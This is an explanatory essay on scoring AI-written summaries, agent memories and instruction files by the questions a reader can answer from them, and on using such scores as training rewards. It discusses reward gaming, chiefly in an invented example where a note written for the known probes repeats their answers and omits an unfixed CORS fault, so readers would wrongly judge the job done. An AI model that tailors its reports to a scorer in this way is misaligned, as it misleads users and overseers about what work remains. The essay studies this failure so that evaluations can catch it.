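# Writing for anticipated questions: when it makes a text useful and when it games the score

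## Scoring a text by the questions a reader can answer from it

Question-based evaluation measures how useful a text is by how well a reader can answer questions from it. Researchers apply it to texts that AI systems write for later use, such as summaries, memories, research reports and instruction files, and developers also train models on the resulting scores. These texts are usually much shorter than their source material, so the writer has to leave most of it out. A writer that expects certain questions can keep the information that answers them. Sometimes this makes the text useful, but sometimes it raises the score without helping the people who rely on the text later.

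Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a login page that gives users with valid passwords a 401, the code a web server returns when it refuses access. Over 178 messages, the assistant reads the login code, finds a misconfigured CORS policy (the setting that decides which other websites may call the service), and then traces the fault to an expired connection to Redis, the database that stores users' sessions. It repairs the connection, adds retries and gets the failing tests to pass. The conversation now runs to 89,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software has to make room. A model writes a short note about the conversation, and the software deletes the conversation itself. A second model must then use only the note to answer what the original error was and which endpoint (the address on the server) returned it.

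The session comes from Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), a comparison of three compression methods by a company that makes coding agents. With one compressed version, the model could name the error code, the endpoint and the stale Redis connection, while with another it could report only that logins had been failing and that some configuration had needed fixing. Factory ranked its own method first, so this report uses the test but does not rely on the ranking. This kind of compression is routine. Inspect, the testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, has an option to replace the conversation history with a model's summary of it.

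### The scoring loop

Without the login fault, the procedure looks like this.

1. Someone picks a source, which may be a conversation, a document or a pile of search results.
2. A model reads the source and writes the text that will stand in for it. The model is the writer and the text is the artifact. The budget is the greatest length the artifact may have.
3. The tester takes the source away.
4. A reader, usually another model and sometimes a person, gets the artifact and a question, and answers. A question that someone puts to the reader in order to score the artifact is a probe.
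5. A judge compares the answer with a reference answer and awards credit, either all or nothing or somewhere between 0 and 1.
6. The average credit over all the probes is the score.

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to keep a memory of long conversations. In the last step of scoring, if the reader gets *l* of *m* questions right, the score is *l*/*m*.

Without a length limit, the writer could copy out the whole source and score perfectly. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) sets a hard limit. Its writer reads a scientific paper in up to 25 chunks of 500 tokens each and keeps a running summary that may never exceed 500 tokens. Wang and colleagues instead reward brevity with a bonus equal to 1 minus the ratio of the memory's length to the source's length.

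Neither device checks whether the writer kept the right things. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore add trap probes in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, a memory-writing model from Tencent. These are questions about greetings, vague praise and other chatter that should not have been stored in long-term memory. The correct answer to a trap is that the memory holds no such record.

The reader has to stay the same throughout. Fei and colleagues point out that if developers train the writer and the reader together, answers may improve because the reader got better, while the memory stays as patchy as before. They therefore keep the reader and the judge fixed during training, and they hide the reference answer from the reader and the memory from the judge.

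Having a reader answer from the text can reveal problems that a judge would miss by looking for the answer in the text directly. A memory can hold the right answer next to an outdated one, and a judge who only checks whether the right answer is present will pass it. A reader who has to commit to one answer may well pick the wrong one, as a real user of the memory might.

Readers also guess, so Jeong and colleagues add a fifth option, "Insufficient information", to their four-answer multiple-choice questions. A correct answer scores 1, the fifth option scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 1/3. A blind guess among the four answers then scores 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (−1/3) = 0 on average, the same as choosing the fifth option. A reader may also know the answer from its training rather than from the summary. To limit this, Jeong and colleagues test on papers more recent than the model's training data.

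### From score to training reward

A score that a program can compute can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. Here each attempt is an artifact and the reward is its score, often with a term for length added.

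Fei and colleagues, for example, have the writer produce eight versions of a memory from the same stretch of conversation. Training then reinforces what the writer did in versions that scored above the group's average and discourages what it did in those that scored below. The idea predates today's chatbots. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2018) turned human-written abstracts into fill-in-the-blank questions and rewarded a summarizer for keeping content that helped answer them.

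Training on such a reward takes far more probes than users are likely to supply. Fei and colleagues note that a long series of conversations can hold hundreds of useful facts, while a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, asks about only a few, so most of what the writer stores never affects the reward. They therefore generated questions about each stretch of roughly ten exchanges. After filtering the questions and capping the number per stretch, they kept 164,576 ordinary probes and 8,599 traps. The questions were drawn from the conversations and reflected an annotator's idea of what was worth remembering. The people who would use the memory had no part in choosing them.

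### Why score texts this way

Question-based scoring is attractive because, unlike older measures of a text's surface features, it measures what a reader can do with the text. ROUGE, for many years the standard measure for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As Factory notes, a summary can score well this way and still lack the one file path the agent needs to continue.

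Polished writing can also mislead human readers and model judges. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had AI systems write surveys of research fields, then gave a model quizzes to answer from each survey's text alone. The AI-written surveys were fluent and sensibly structured, but they fell well short of surveys by human experts on the quizzes, especially on questions about the specifics of the topic.

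Instruction files also have to be tested, because reading them doesn't show whether they help. Many programmers keep a file called AGENTS.md in their projects to guide coding agents, and the companies behind the agents recommend it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) compared agents with and without such files and found that the files generally did not help agents complete more tasks, and raised the cost of running them by over 20% on average.

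Questions with known answers are also much easier to get than examples of ideal artifacts. Developers need such examples to train a writer by imitation, but nobody quite knows what an ideal memory looks like. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning because they had no existing model that kept memories reliably enough to copy.

### What people score, and nuggets

This kind of scoring has been used longest on summaries. Arumae and Liu (2019) argued in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* that a good summary should stand in for the document when someone has an important question to answer.

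Agent memories are the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions or during a long task. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,000 test questions for 100 long synthetic conversations. The questions cover ten abilities, from recalling a detail to reconciling two contradictory statements. *AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the working notes that agents keep while reading long documents. It gives a reader only the question and the notes.

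Instruction files are meant to change what an agent does, so they need a different kind of test. In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) have a fixed worker agent attempt the same task twice, once with the old instruction file and once with the edited one, and reward the edit only if the worker does better with the edited file. A single run wouldn't show whether the edit helped, because a capable worker may succeed on an easy task whatever the file contains.

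Besides quizzes like those of Sun and colleagues, the usual way to score research reports is by nuggets, the facts that a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search technology. An assessor lists the nuggets, marks each as "vital" or "okay", and then notes which ones appear in each system's answer. For a query about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, one vital nugget was that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. A report's nugget recall is the share of the listed nuggets that it contains.

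Those nuggets were short statements. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) proposes nuggets that each consist of a question and its accepted answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the advantage with a small example in *DoGMaTiQ*, where one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 meters. These would count as two facts if nuggets were statements, and a report would seem to need both, but they count once as accepted answers to the same question. A question nugget works like any other probe, except that the judge often looks for the answer directly in the report, without a separate reader.

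### Two notes with the same score

In the login fault example, the scorer might have four probes: Which error code did users get? Which endpoint returned it? Which connection had expired? Were the tests passing at the end? Below are two invented notes about the session, each 42 words long.

> Valid users got a 401 from /api/auth/login because the session store held an expired Redis connection. We fixed the connection pooling and added retries; all tests now pass. We have not yet fixed the CORS policy, which is misconfigured.

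> Original error code: 401. Endpoint that returned it: /api/auth/login. Expired connection: Redis. Tests at the end of the session: all passing. To repeat, the original error code was 401, the endpoint was /api/auth/login, the expired connection was Redis, and all tests passed.

A reader can answer all four probes correctly from either note. The first note was written for a programmer returning to the job, while the second was written for the scorer. The second note's writer knew the four probes, answered them, and spent the remaining words repeating the answers. Suppose the programmer asks the next morning what is left to do. The CORS policy still needs repair, since Factory's account of the session includes no fix for it, and a reader of the first note will say so. A reader of the second note knows only that the tests pass, and may reasonably reply that the job is finished.

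The judge receives four correct answers for each note, so the loop scores both the same, and training on that score would reinforce them equally. If the repetition makes the reader slightly more reliable, the second note would score higher.

Tailoring is choosing what an artifact contains based on the questions expected of it, and both writers did it. Tailoring isn't wrong in itself; summarizing a document for a question known in advance is an established task called query-focused summarization. The first writer tailored the note to its intended distribution, roughly the questions the note exists to answer. The second tailored it to the scoring sample, the particular probes used to compute the score. Most people would call the second note gaming, meaning tailoring that raises the score without the usefulness the score is supposed to show, although harder cases need a more careful definition.

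*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) shows how far a scorer's questions can be from what users need. For four months, 40 people talked to an AI diary companion that switched among seven memory set-ups. Accuracy on the usual benchmark questions ranged from 19.7% with the weakest set-up to 70.1% with the strongest, but users' satisfaction did not change. Memory visibly came into play in about 1.4% of users' turns, whereas four existing benchmarks attach a question to roughly 15% to 24% of turns. All seven set-ups included a summary of earlier conversations, so the finding applies only to memory added on top of a summary, and nobody in the study was gaming the benchmark. Even so, the benchmark score was a poor guide to what users wanted from the companion's memory.

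The first note also leaves out some information, such as which files the assistant read and how it found the cause. A programmer who came back wanting to know why two of the tests had failed along the way couldn't find out from it.

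## Why a short text has to be written for some questions

A longer note about the login fault could have explained the two failed tests, but it would still have left something out, because no note much shorter than the conversation can answer every question that the conversation could. The usual case for tailoring starts from this shortage of room:

1. The budget is smaller than the source, so the artifact will lack the answers to some questions that the source could answer.
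2. The writer's choices decide which questions those are.
3. So the writer should choose with the expected questions in mind.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a text's value lies in what its readers can do with it. Someone who thinks a summary should follow its source's emphasis, whatever readers want, could agree about the budget and the writer's choices and still reject the conclusion.

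### Which answers get lost

A short text must lose some answers when there are fewer possible texts than possible sources. Suppose a source records ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sources. A note of nine bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1) can take only 2⁹ = 512 forms, so at least two different sources must share the same note. Those sources differ on at least one fact, but a reader who has only the note will give the same answer about that fact for both, so one of the answers will be wrong however good the writer is.

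Real sources often contain repetition. An agent's transcript may include the same file three times, for example, so a writer can often cut a lot before any answer is lost. The counting argument also holds only if all ten facts may come up. If people will only ever ask about one of them, a single bit is enough. A writer therefore has to favor some questions only when the budget is too small to answer all the expected ones, which is a stronger condition than the budget being smaller than the source.

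One way around the problem is to keep the source and write a new summary for each question. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost for a coding session of 800,000 tokens, using the July 2026 rates for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Reading the history costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs another $5 and takes about 26 minutes. The agent would incur this cost and delay for every question, which is why most coding agents keep the full record on disk but work from a compressed version. Searching the stored record is cheaper, but the agent first has to recognize that there is something to look for.

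Some of the loss may come from the reader failing to use what the artifact holds, so the writer's share has to be measured. *WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) measured it on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. A history averages 121,000 tokens over about 50 sessions, and the memory systems had to cut it to 5,000. The same reader then answered from three inputs: the original messages that contain the answer, the whole compressed memory, and the few memory entries that a search for the question turned up. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word.

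The reader scored 0.53 with the original messages, 0.44 with an ordinary model-written summary, and 0.38 with only the parts of the summary that the search found. Writing the summary therefore lowered the score by up to 0.09, since the reader may also have had trouble with the summary's format, and searching it lowered the score by another 0.06. With a cruder memory that kept the most recent passages word for word and dropped the rest, the reader scored only 0.22 before any searching.

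The writer's choices clearly matter, but nearly half the answers failed even when the reader had exactly the right messages. This was no doubt partly because correct answers that used different wording got no credit.

Some of the omissions led to wrong answers rather than missing ones. In one history, the user mentioned dropping an advanced Python course. The summary recorded that the user was taking programming courses, so when asked whether the user was still taking the Python course, the reader answered yes.

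### How much room a set of questions needs

If the expected questions determine how much space the artifact needs, we should be able to calculate how much. Tirmazi and colleagues do this for context compaction, which is what software developers call the process applied to the login conversation. They use ideas from communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that counts the bits two parties must exchange to work something out together.

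In the one-way version, Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it that Alice doesn't know. She sends Bob one message, and he has to answer from the message alone. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the smallest message length that lets them keep Bob's error within a chosen limit.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length is also the smallest possible budget for compaction. A compaction method consists of two functions. Cond turns the source *X* into a message of at most *B* bits, and Int turns that message and a question *q* into the answer Int(Cond(*X*), *q*). Alice's and Bob's strategies are the same two functions, so any compaction method gives them a way to communicate with the same length and the same errors, and vice versa. The proof is little more than a change of names, but it means that existing results about particular kinds of question now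 apply to summaries and memories.

One of their examples shows how much the questions matter. Suppose an agent has scanned a software project and recorded the *N* outside packages it uses. The user may later ask whether any of these appear on a list of packages with known security holes. The list might name just one package, which could be any in existence. To guarantee a correct answer, the message has to show whether the project uses each possible package, which means it has to specify the whole set.

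If a package's name takes *m* bits, there are 2^*m* possible packages and the message needs at least *N*(*m* − log₂ *N*) bits. A plain list of the names takes *N* × *m* bits. When the project uses only a tiny fraction of all possible packages, that is hardly more than the minimum, so no summary can be much shorter than the list. But if the user will ask about only one package, and the agent knows which, a single bit is enough.

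It also matters how freely the writer can choose the text's form. Some tools compact a conversation only by selecting what to keep, for instance by dropping the oldest messages, while others have a model write something new. Suppose the source can be any subset of *n* possible items, naming each item takes log₂ *n* bits, and the question is which items the source contained.

A writer who can compose freely sends an *n*-bit checklist, with one bit for each possible item. A writer who can only copy items needs room for *n* log₂ *n* bits. Each possible source must produce a different selection of copied items, or the reader would confuse two sources. There are exactly as many selections as sources, so every selection gets used, including the one that keeps all *n* items. With 1,024 possible items, the checklist takes 1,024 bits and copying takes up to 10,240.

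These results show how short a message could be in principle, but a language model may not be able to write or read such a message. Tirmazi and colleagues therefore tested a commercial product, the compaction service in Anthropic's API, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and explained in the prompt that later questions would only be about whether a given address had been on the list. They asked for as few wrong answers as possible and allowed any representation that would help.

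For comparison, they used a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is on a list and takes very little space. It begins as a row of zeros. A few fixed formulas turn each item on the list into positions in the row, and the filter puts a 1 at each. To check an item, a program works out its positions with the same formulas. If any of them holds a 0, the item was never on the list. If they all hold a 1, the item was probably there, although other items may have put 1s in the same positions.

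The service wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits (1,800 characters). The model answered 200 questions from each summary, half about addresses on the list and half about others. In three runs it got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of them wrong, no better than chance. A Bloom filter with *B* bits for *N* items has an error rate of ½ · e^(−(ln 2)² *B*/*N*) on such a mix of questions, or about 32% at this size. The model got only 2% wrong when it could see the full list, so the information must have been lost in the compaction.

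The summaries described the list in general terms. One mentioned PayPal phishing pages, genealogy sites and a lot of Canadian hockey content. That would help someone who wanted to know roughly what the list contained, but according to the prompt, nobody would ask that. Copying addresses into the summary wouldn't have made the service work either. At around 60 characters per address, a summary of that length had room for only about 30 of the 15,000. The Bloom filter does better because it doesn't store the text of the addresses.

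The comparison is somewhat unfair to the service, since a program reads a Bloom filter, and whether a language model could reliably decode one is an open question. Tirmazi and colleagues also present the result as a snapshot of one service with one prompt and one kind of question. The result still exposes a gap in the case for tailoring. The writer had exact information about what kind of question was coming, but this didn't help because the writer used a form of writing that could not answer it.

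### Summaries for a purpose

Researchers on automatic summarization were arguing about whether to tailor summaries to their readers long before AI agents existed. In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Spärck Jones (1998) argued that what a summary should contain depends on who will use it, in what situation and for what purpose. She rejected the common hope that one good summary could serve everybody by keeping whatever was important in the source, calling the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Even a summary that mirrors its source makes unstated assumptions, for example that its readers know as much about the subject as the source's readers did.

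Her example was a service that sends librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. She thought the proper test was whether librarians would make the same purchases from the summaries as from the full reviews. She considered it only a rough preliminary test to check whether each summary contains the review's main points.

This argument supports tailoring, but it is also a reason for caution about scoring by questions. A long document can raise an enormous number of questions, so someone has to choose which ones to use. In *Automatic summarising*, a later review with the same main title, Spärck Jones (2007) judged the method "methodologically unsound" unless knowledge of the summary's purpose dictates the questions. She had already conceded in the 1998 paper that nobody can fully specify the purpose, because people make summaries for future use.

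A writer who doesn't trust any forecast could try to prepare for the worst case instead. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish the two aims. In one setting, the source and the question come from a known probability distribution, and the writer wants a low average error. In the other, an opponent who can't see the message picks the source and question that will produce the largest error, and the writer wants a low error even then.

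A method that does well on average may fail badly on a question that rarely comes up. Guarding against every case avoids this, but for the same permitted error it never takes less space and may take far more, as with the software packages. So the advice to write for the expected questions suits people who care about average performance, or who can give enough weight to a rare but disastrous question. The next section covers how to set such weights.

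The early experiments mostly concerned questions that the writer could see. In *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, Tombros and Sanderson compared summaries that a search engine tailored to the user's query with the usual alternative in 1998, a document's title and first few sentences. People with the tailored summaries judged more quickly and more accurately which documents were relevant. But recognizing a relevant document is easy, and Spärck Jones noted that very different summaries had supported it equally well.

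The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took up harder questions in 2005. In earlier years, its assessors had compared each system's summary with a person's. But people who summarize the same documents choose different content and levels of detail, so a system had no clear target. In NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, the organizers announced a move towards tasks with a clear user in mind, in which every summary would have to answer a question.

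In the task that *DUC 2005* (Dang, 2006) describes, assessors wrote 50 topics and chose 25 to 50 newspaper articles for each. One topic asked what American tobacco companies had done to expand abroad in the early 1990s, where they had done it, and how their parent companies had fared. The assessor also stated whether the answer should be general or specific. Systems and people then had 250 words to answer. The question served the user, but it was also meant to make the human summaries agree more, which implies that "summarize this" leaves too much open.

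The task was hard even though the question was given. A person needed about five hours to write one summary. Only eight of the 31 participating systems did significantly better than a baseline that copied the first 250 words of the newest article. When assessors rated how much of the requested information each summary supplied, every human writer did significantly better than every system. Dang reports that even the best systems had trouble finding sentences that answered a complex question, rather than sentences typical of the documents.

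Systems could also respond to the wording of a question without doing much to answer it. In *Query-Focused Summaries or Query-Biased Summaries?*, Katragadda and Varma (2009) found that high-scoring DUC systems used far more of the question's own words in their summaries than human summarizers did.

Later datasets applied the format to other kinds of text. QMSum (2021) pairs questions with meeting transcripts, and SQuALITY (2022) pairs them with short stories.

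Engineers trying to shorten the input to language models arrived at the same distinction. A query-aware method uses the question to decide how to shorten a text, and a query-agnostic method does not. *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference* (Jha, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) had two small models write both kinds of summary for GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer from. On three of six question-answering datasets, answers from the query-aware summaries scored roughly 3 to 6 points higher out of 100, often at more than forty times compression. The gains on the other three were smaller or depended on the model.

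QMSum showed no gain, but its score was word overlap (ROUGE), which may not reflect a better answer. The query-agnostic summaries also had some help from the question, because a separate model used it to choose which of them the reader would see. The experiment therefore probably understates how much knowing the question helps, at least for models of that generation.

### Guessing the questions in advance

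Whoever writes the note about the login fault has to do so before the programmer returns with a question. Yu and colleagues propose a method for this situation, which they call Expected Predictive Compression. Its goal is to find the memory *m*, no longer than the budget *B*, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ *w*(*q*) · *L*(*A*(*x*, *q*), *A*(*m*, *q*))

*x* is a stretch of conversation, *q* is a question someone might later ask about it, and *w*(*q*) is how likely that question is. *A*(*x*, *q*) is the reader's answer from the full conversation, and *A*(*m*, *q*) is its answer from the memory *m*. *L* measures how much worse the second answer is than the first.

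Suppose the login note has room for one more sentence. There is a 50% chance that the programmer will ask what is left to repair, which is the CORS policy, and a 5% chance that they will ask why two tests failed. If the penalty for a missing answer is 1, leaving out the CORS policy adds 0.5 to the sum and leaving out the tests adds 0.05, so the CORS policy goes in. The formula compares the reader's answer from the memory with their answer from the full conversation. If the reader misunderstands the conversation, a memory that leads to the same mistake adds nothing to the sum.

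At the time of writing, nobody has the true list of questions or their likelihoods, so the method guesses. For each chat session, a model writes five questions that someone might later ask, and all five count equally. A second call to the model looks for the smallest piece of evidence that would answer each one. The method then merges overlapping pieces and gives each a utility:

utility = 1.0 × coverage + 0.5 × specificity − 0.3 × redundancy

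Coverage is the number of guessed questions that the piece supports. A piece scores higher on specificity if it contains names, dates and numbers, and it loses points for redundancy if it overlaps with what the memory already holds. The method repeatedly adds the piece with the highest utility until there is no room left.

Each entry in the finished memory has a guessed question, the evidence that answers it, and a pointer to the source. In one sample entry, the question is what food the user prefers, the evidence is that the user prefers Thai to Italian, and the pointer is to turn 3 of session 12. The memory has 5,000 tokens for about 50 sessions, or around 100 per session on average, and the guessed questions take up some of those.

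Yu and colleagues compared this method with the ordinary model-written summary on all 500 LongMemEval questions, using the same writing model for both. The scores below are averages over three readers (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), each of which saw the whole memory.

| Budget in tokens | Share of an average history | Model-written summary | Expected Predictive Compression | Gain |
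|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 4.1% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 8.3% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 16.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

These readers scored 0.53 with the original evidence, so at 20,000 tokens the plain summary already supported nearly every answer they could get right, and guessing the questions could add almost nothing. At 2,000 tokens, guessing the questions raised the score by a third, as expected from the argument from scarcity. A designer with a generous token budget may therefore not need to guess at all.

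Part of the gain comes from an extra model call, since Expected Predictive Compression calls the model twice per session and the summarizer calls it once. When Yu and colleagues gave the summarizer a second call to make its text denser, its score with GPT-5.2 as the reader rose from 0.46 to 0.48, while Expected Predictive Compression reached 0.51. The second call therefore accounts for 0.02 of the 0.05 gain.

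The rest seems to come from the questions. Without the guessing step, the method scored 0.05 lower, level with the plain summary. With random questions instead of guessed ones, it scored only 0.01 above the plain summary. The full method's gain over the plain summary was 0.10 on test questions that resembled a guessed question and 0.04 on the others. The 0.04 gain suggests that guessing made the writer keep useful details even when the guess was off.

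A sceptic can object that the prompt steered the model's guesses towards the test. The designers prompted the model to prefer questions about factual details, names, dates, numbers, preferences, plans, changes over time, decisions and negations, which closely match what LongMemEval tests. On this view, the method did well because its designers had described the test to the model, and the result would have been different on another test.

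One reply is that people do ask chat assistants about dates, preferences and plans, so a memory that keeps these details helps users and also improves the benchmark score. That is plausible, but Yu and colleagues offer no evidence about real users, only an invented example of someone trying to remember a Thai restaurant.

The stronger reply is that both writers had nearly the same list, so the list can't explain much of the difference between them. The prompt for the plain summary also listed names, dates, numbers, preferences, negations, changes and decisions as things to cover, and it included an instruction not to guess future questions.

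The plain summary is less neutral than its query-agnostic label suggests, because a list of the kinds of fact worth keeping is already a forecast of what people will ask. Spärck Jones found similar hidden assumptions in summaries that merely mirror their source. The experiment therefore compares a writer who has only a general forecast with one who must also turn it into specific questions about each session. The second writer did better on the kind of question that both expected.

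The method's lead was smaller on other kinds of questions. On LoCoMo, a second benchmark of long conversations, the gain was 0.06 on factual questions but only 0.02 on questions that required inference or were designed to mislead the reader. A designer whose users mostly want help reasoning about their past conversations would gain less from this method, or would need to start from a different list.

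## Which questions the text is meant to serve

The list of details in Yu and colleagues' prompts reflected a judgment about what people ask chat assistants. Every question-based score depends on a similar judgment, and two people who disagree about it can also disagree about whether the same summary is good. Putting the judgment into numbers makes it easier to see where they differ.

The intended distribution is the set of questions an artifact should serve, with a weight for each question *q*:

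*W*(*q*) = *f*(*q*) × *c*(*q*)

Here *f*(*q*) is question *q*'s share of all the questions that come up, and *c*(*q*) is how much harm a wrong answer does. An artifact's value is the sum of the weights of the questions that a reader can answer correctly from it. Dividing this sum by the total weight of all the questions gives a share between 0 and 1.

A question can come up without anybody asking it. A nurse who gives a patient penicillin without checking for an allergy needs to know whether the patient is allergic, so that question counts towards *f* even though she never asks it. If *f* covered only spoken or typed questions, some of the most dangerous omissions would have no weight.

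The scoring sample may be a fair draw from the intended distribution, or it may just be the probes that were quickest to write. The writer may also forecast the questions itself, as in Expected Predictive Compression. That forecast can miss the intended distribution because the writer doesn't know what readers will ask. It can also come to match the scoring sample instead, because training rewards the writer only for answers to the probes.

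### A note with room for two facts

Suppose a clinic writes a note whenever one nurse hands a patient over to another. One patient's note has room for only two of four facts: the dose of a new medicine, the date of the next appointment, a dietary restriction and an allergy. Of the questions that nurses later have to answer, 50% are about the dose, 30% the appointment, 15% the diet and 5% the allergy. Each question requires one fact, and a nurse who doesn't have it answers incorrectly. A tester scores the note with four test questions, two of which happen to be about the dose and two about the diet.

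| Facts in the note | Probes answered | Real questions answered | Value if an allergy mistake costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, appointment | 2 of 4 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Dose, diet | 4 of 4 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Dose, allergy | 2 of 4 | 55% | 1.50 |
| Appointment, diet | 2 of 4 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Appointment, allergy | 0 of 4 | 35% | 1.30 |
| Diet, allergy | 2 of 4 | 20% | 1.15 |

Dose and diet get a perfect score on the probes but answer only 65% of real questions. If all mistakes are equally bad, the clinic would do better with dose and appointment, which score half as much but answer 80%. In the last column, a wrong answer about the allergy counts 20 times as much as any other wrong answer. The allergy's weight is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the total for all four facts is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 1 = 1.95. Dose and allergy are now the best pair, with 1.5 out of 1.95.

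If an allergy mistake is *c* times as bad as a missed appointment, the allergy replaces the appointment in the note when 0.05 × *c* is more than 0.30, or when *c* is more than 6. The clinic therefore doesn't need to know that *c* is exactly 20. Staff who can't agree whether it is 10 or 100 can still agree on the note.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes evaluations of language models for marking answers only right or wrong, even though the size of an error matters so much in actual use. It suggests that failing to measure catastrophic errors may help explain why good benchmark results have not always led to successful use in industry.

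The harm from an omission also depends on what readers do when the information is missing. A nurse who sees nothing about allergies may call the ward, which takes a few minutes, or may assume there are none. If nearly every nurse calls, *c* could fall below 6, and the appointment would go back in the note. Writing "check chart for allergies" might have the same effect in less space than naming the allergy, if nurses act on it.

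Even a careful tester could have chosen misleading probes. If the tester draws four probes at random, in proportion to how often each question comes up, the dose-and-diet note scores higher than the dose-and-appointment note about 20% of the time. About 81% of such draws contain no allergy question (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), and the tester would need 59 probes for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Drawing probes in proportion to *f* × *c* and counting them equally is more efficient. With an allergy cost of 20, about 51% of the probes would concern the allergy, 26% the dose, 15% the appointment and 8% the diet. This set would not resemble a normal day's questions at the clinic, but its average would estimate the value in the table's last column divided by 1.95.

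The weights apply to questions rather than facts, which matters when a question needs two facts. Suppose 20 of the 50 percentage points for dose are for questions about whether to take the medicine with the restricted food, which a nurse can answer only with both the dose and the diet. If all mistakes are equally serious, a nurse given the dose and appointment can now answer 60% of questions, while one given the dose and diet can answer 65%. The designer can no longer choose the best two facts by ranking each fact separately.

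### From a test score to the real questions

Schools have a similar problem with exams. A student answers 40 questions, and the school wants to know how well the student understands algebra. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, has spent decades studying when such answers justify a conclusion about what the student understands.

Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, describe assessment as a chain of eight links, running from how the test is given to its effects on students. The links in the middle connect three scores:

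1. The observed score is the result on the questions that the tester used.
2. The assessed-domain score is the average result over all the questions that the tester could equally well have used.
3. The target-domain score is the average result over everything relevant to the intended interpretation, which for an artifact means the intended distribution.

Generalization is the step from the observed score to the assessed domain, and its obvious danger is having too few questions. Extrapolation is the step from the assessed domain to the target. It fails when the test leaves out part of the target or gives it too little weight. Crooks and colleagues say the importance of this danger "cannot be overstated".

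The clinic's four probes could be misleading for either reason. The tester may have a well-balanced bank of questions and have drawn four unrepresentative ones by chance, in which case more probes would solve the problem. Or the bank may contain only questions about dose and diet. The dose-and-diet note would then get a perfect score on every draw, and more probes would only make the tester more confident in a misleading result.

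Extrapolation can also fail because of the test conditions. Crooks and colleagues mention tests that use only multiple-choice questions or impose fixed time limits, when the real tasks have neither. Similarly, the reader in a test of a text may be a language model that goes through every line, while the intended reader is a nurse at the end of a night shift.

Earlier links can break too. The scoring may reward whatever is easiest to rate, and adding up the scores may give some topics more weight than they deserve. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning and gives an example of poor scoring from ImageNet, a test in which models label photographs. Models get five guesses per photograph. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but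 a model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier gets nothing if it misses the exact label.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are sufficient for generalization: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A writer that has seen the probes violates the first condition. They add that weaker conditions can sometimes suffice but require more data.

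Rankings may carry over to new questions even when scores do not. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but the order of the models stayed the same. A designer might therefore hope to use a question-based score only to choose the better of two artifacts, without trusting the exact score.

That is riskier with artifacts. Rankings tend to carry over when one system is better than another at nearly everything, but under a tight budget, an artifact often does better on some questions because it does worse on others. Changing the weights can then reverse the ranking, as it does in the clinic's table.

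Crooks and colleagues' main practical advice is to look for the weakest link, because strengthening the others gains nothing. But people are tempted to work on whatever they can most easily measure, which in question-based scoring is probably the number of probes. It is much easier to generate another thousand probes than to find out whether they concern what readers need.

A sound score can still be wrong for a particular purpose. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane argues that people validate a claim based on scores, or a use of them, and that showing a score means what people say it means does not show that they should use it for a given decision. A set of probes that fairly compares two finished summaries may therefore be a bad training reward. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) report from earlier work that evidence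 gathered when little depends on a school test does not justify using the test to hold people accountable.

### Finding the weights

#### Usage logs

The obvious source for *f* is a record of what people have asked. Logs contain real wording, which matters because test questions tend to be tidier than real ones. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, points out that benchmarks often pair polished questions with documents that answer them, whereas real queries are often vague and only partly match the relevant documents.

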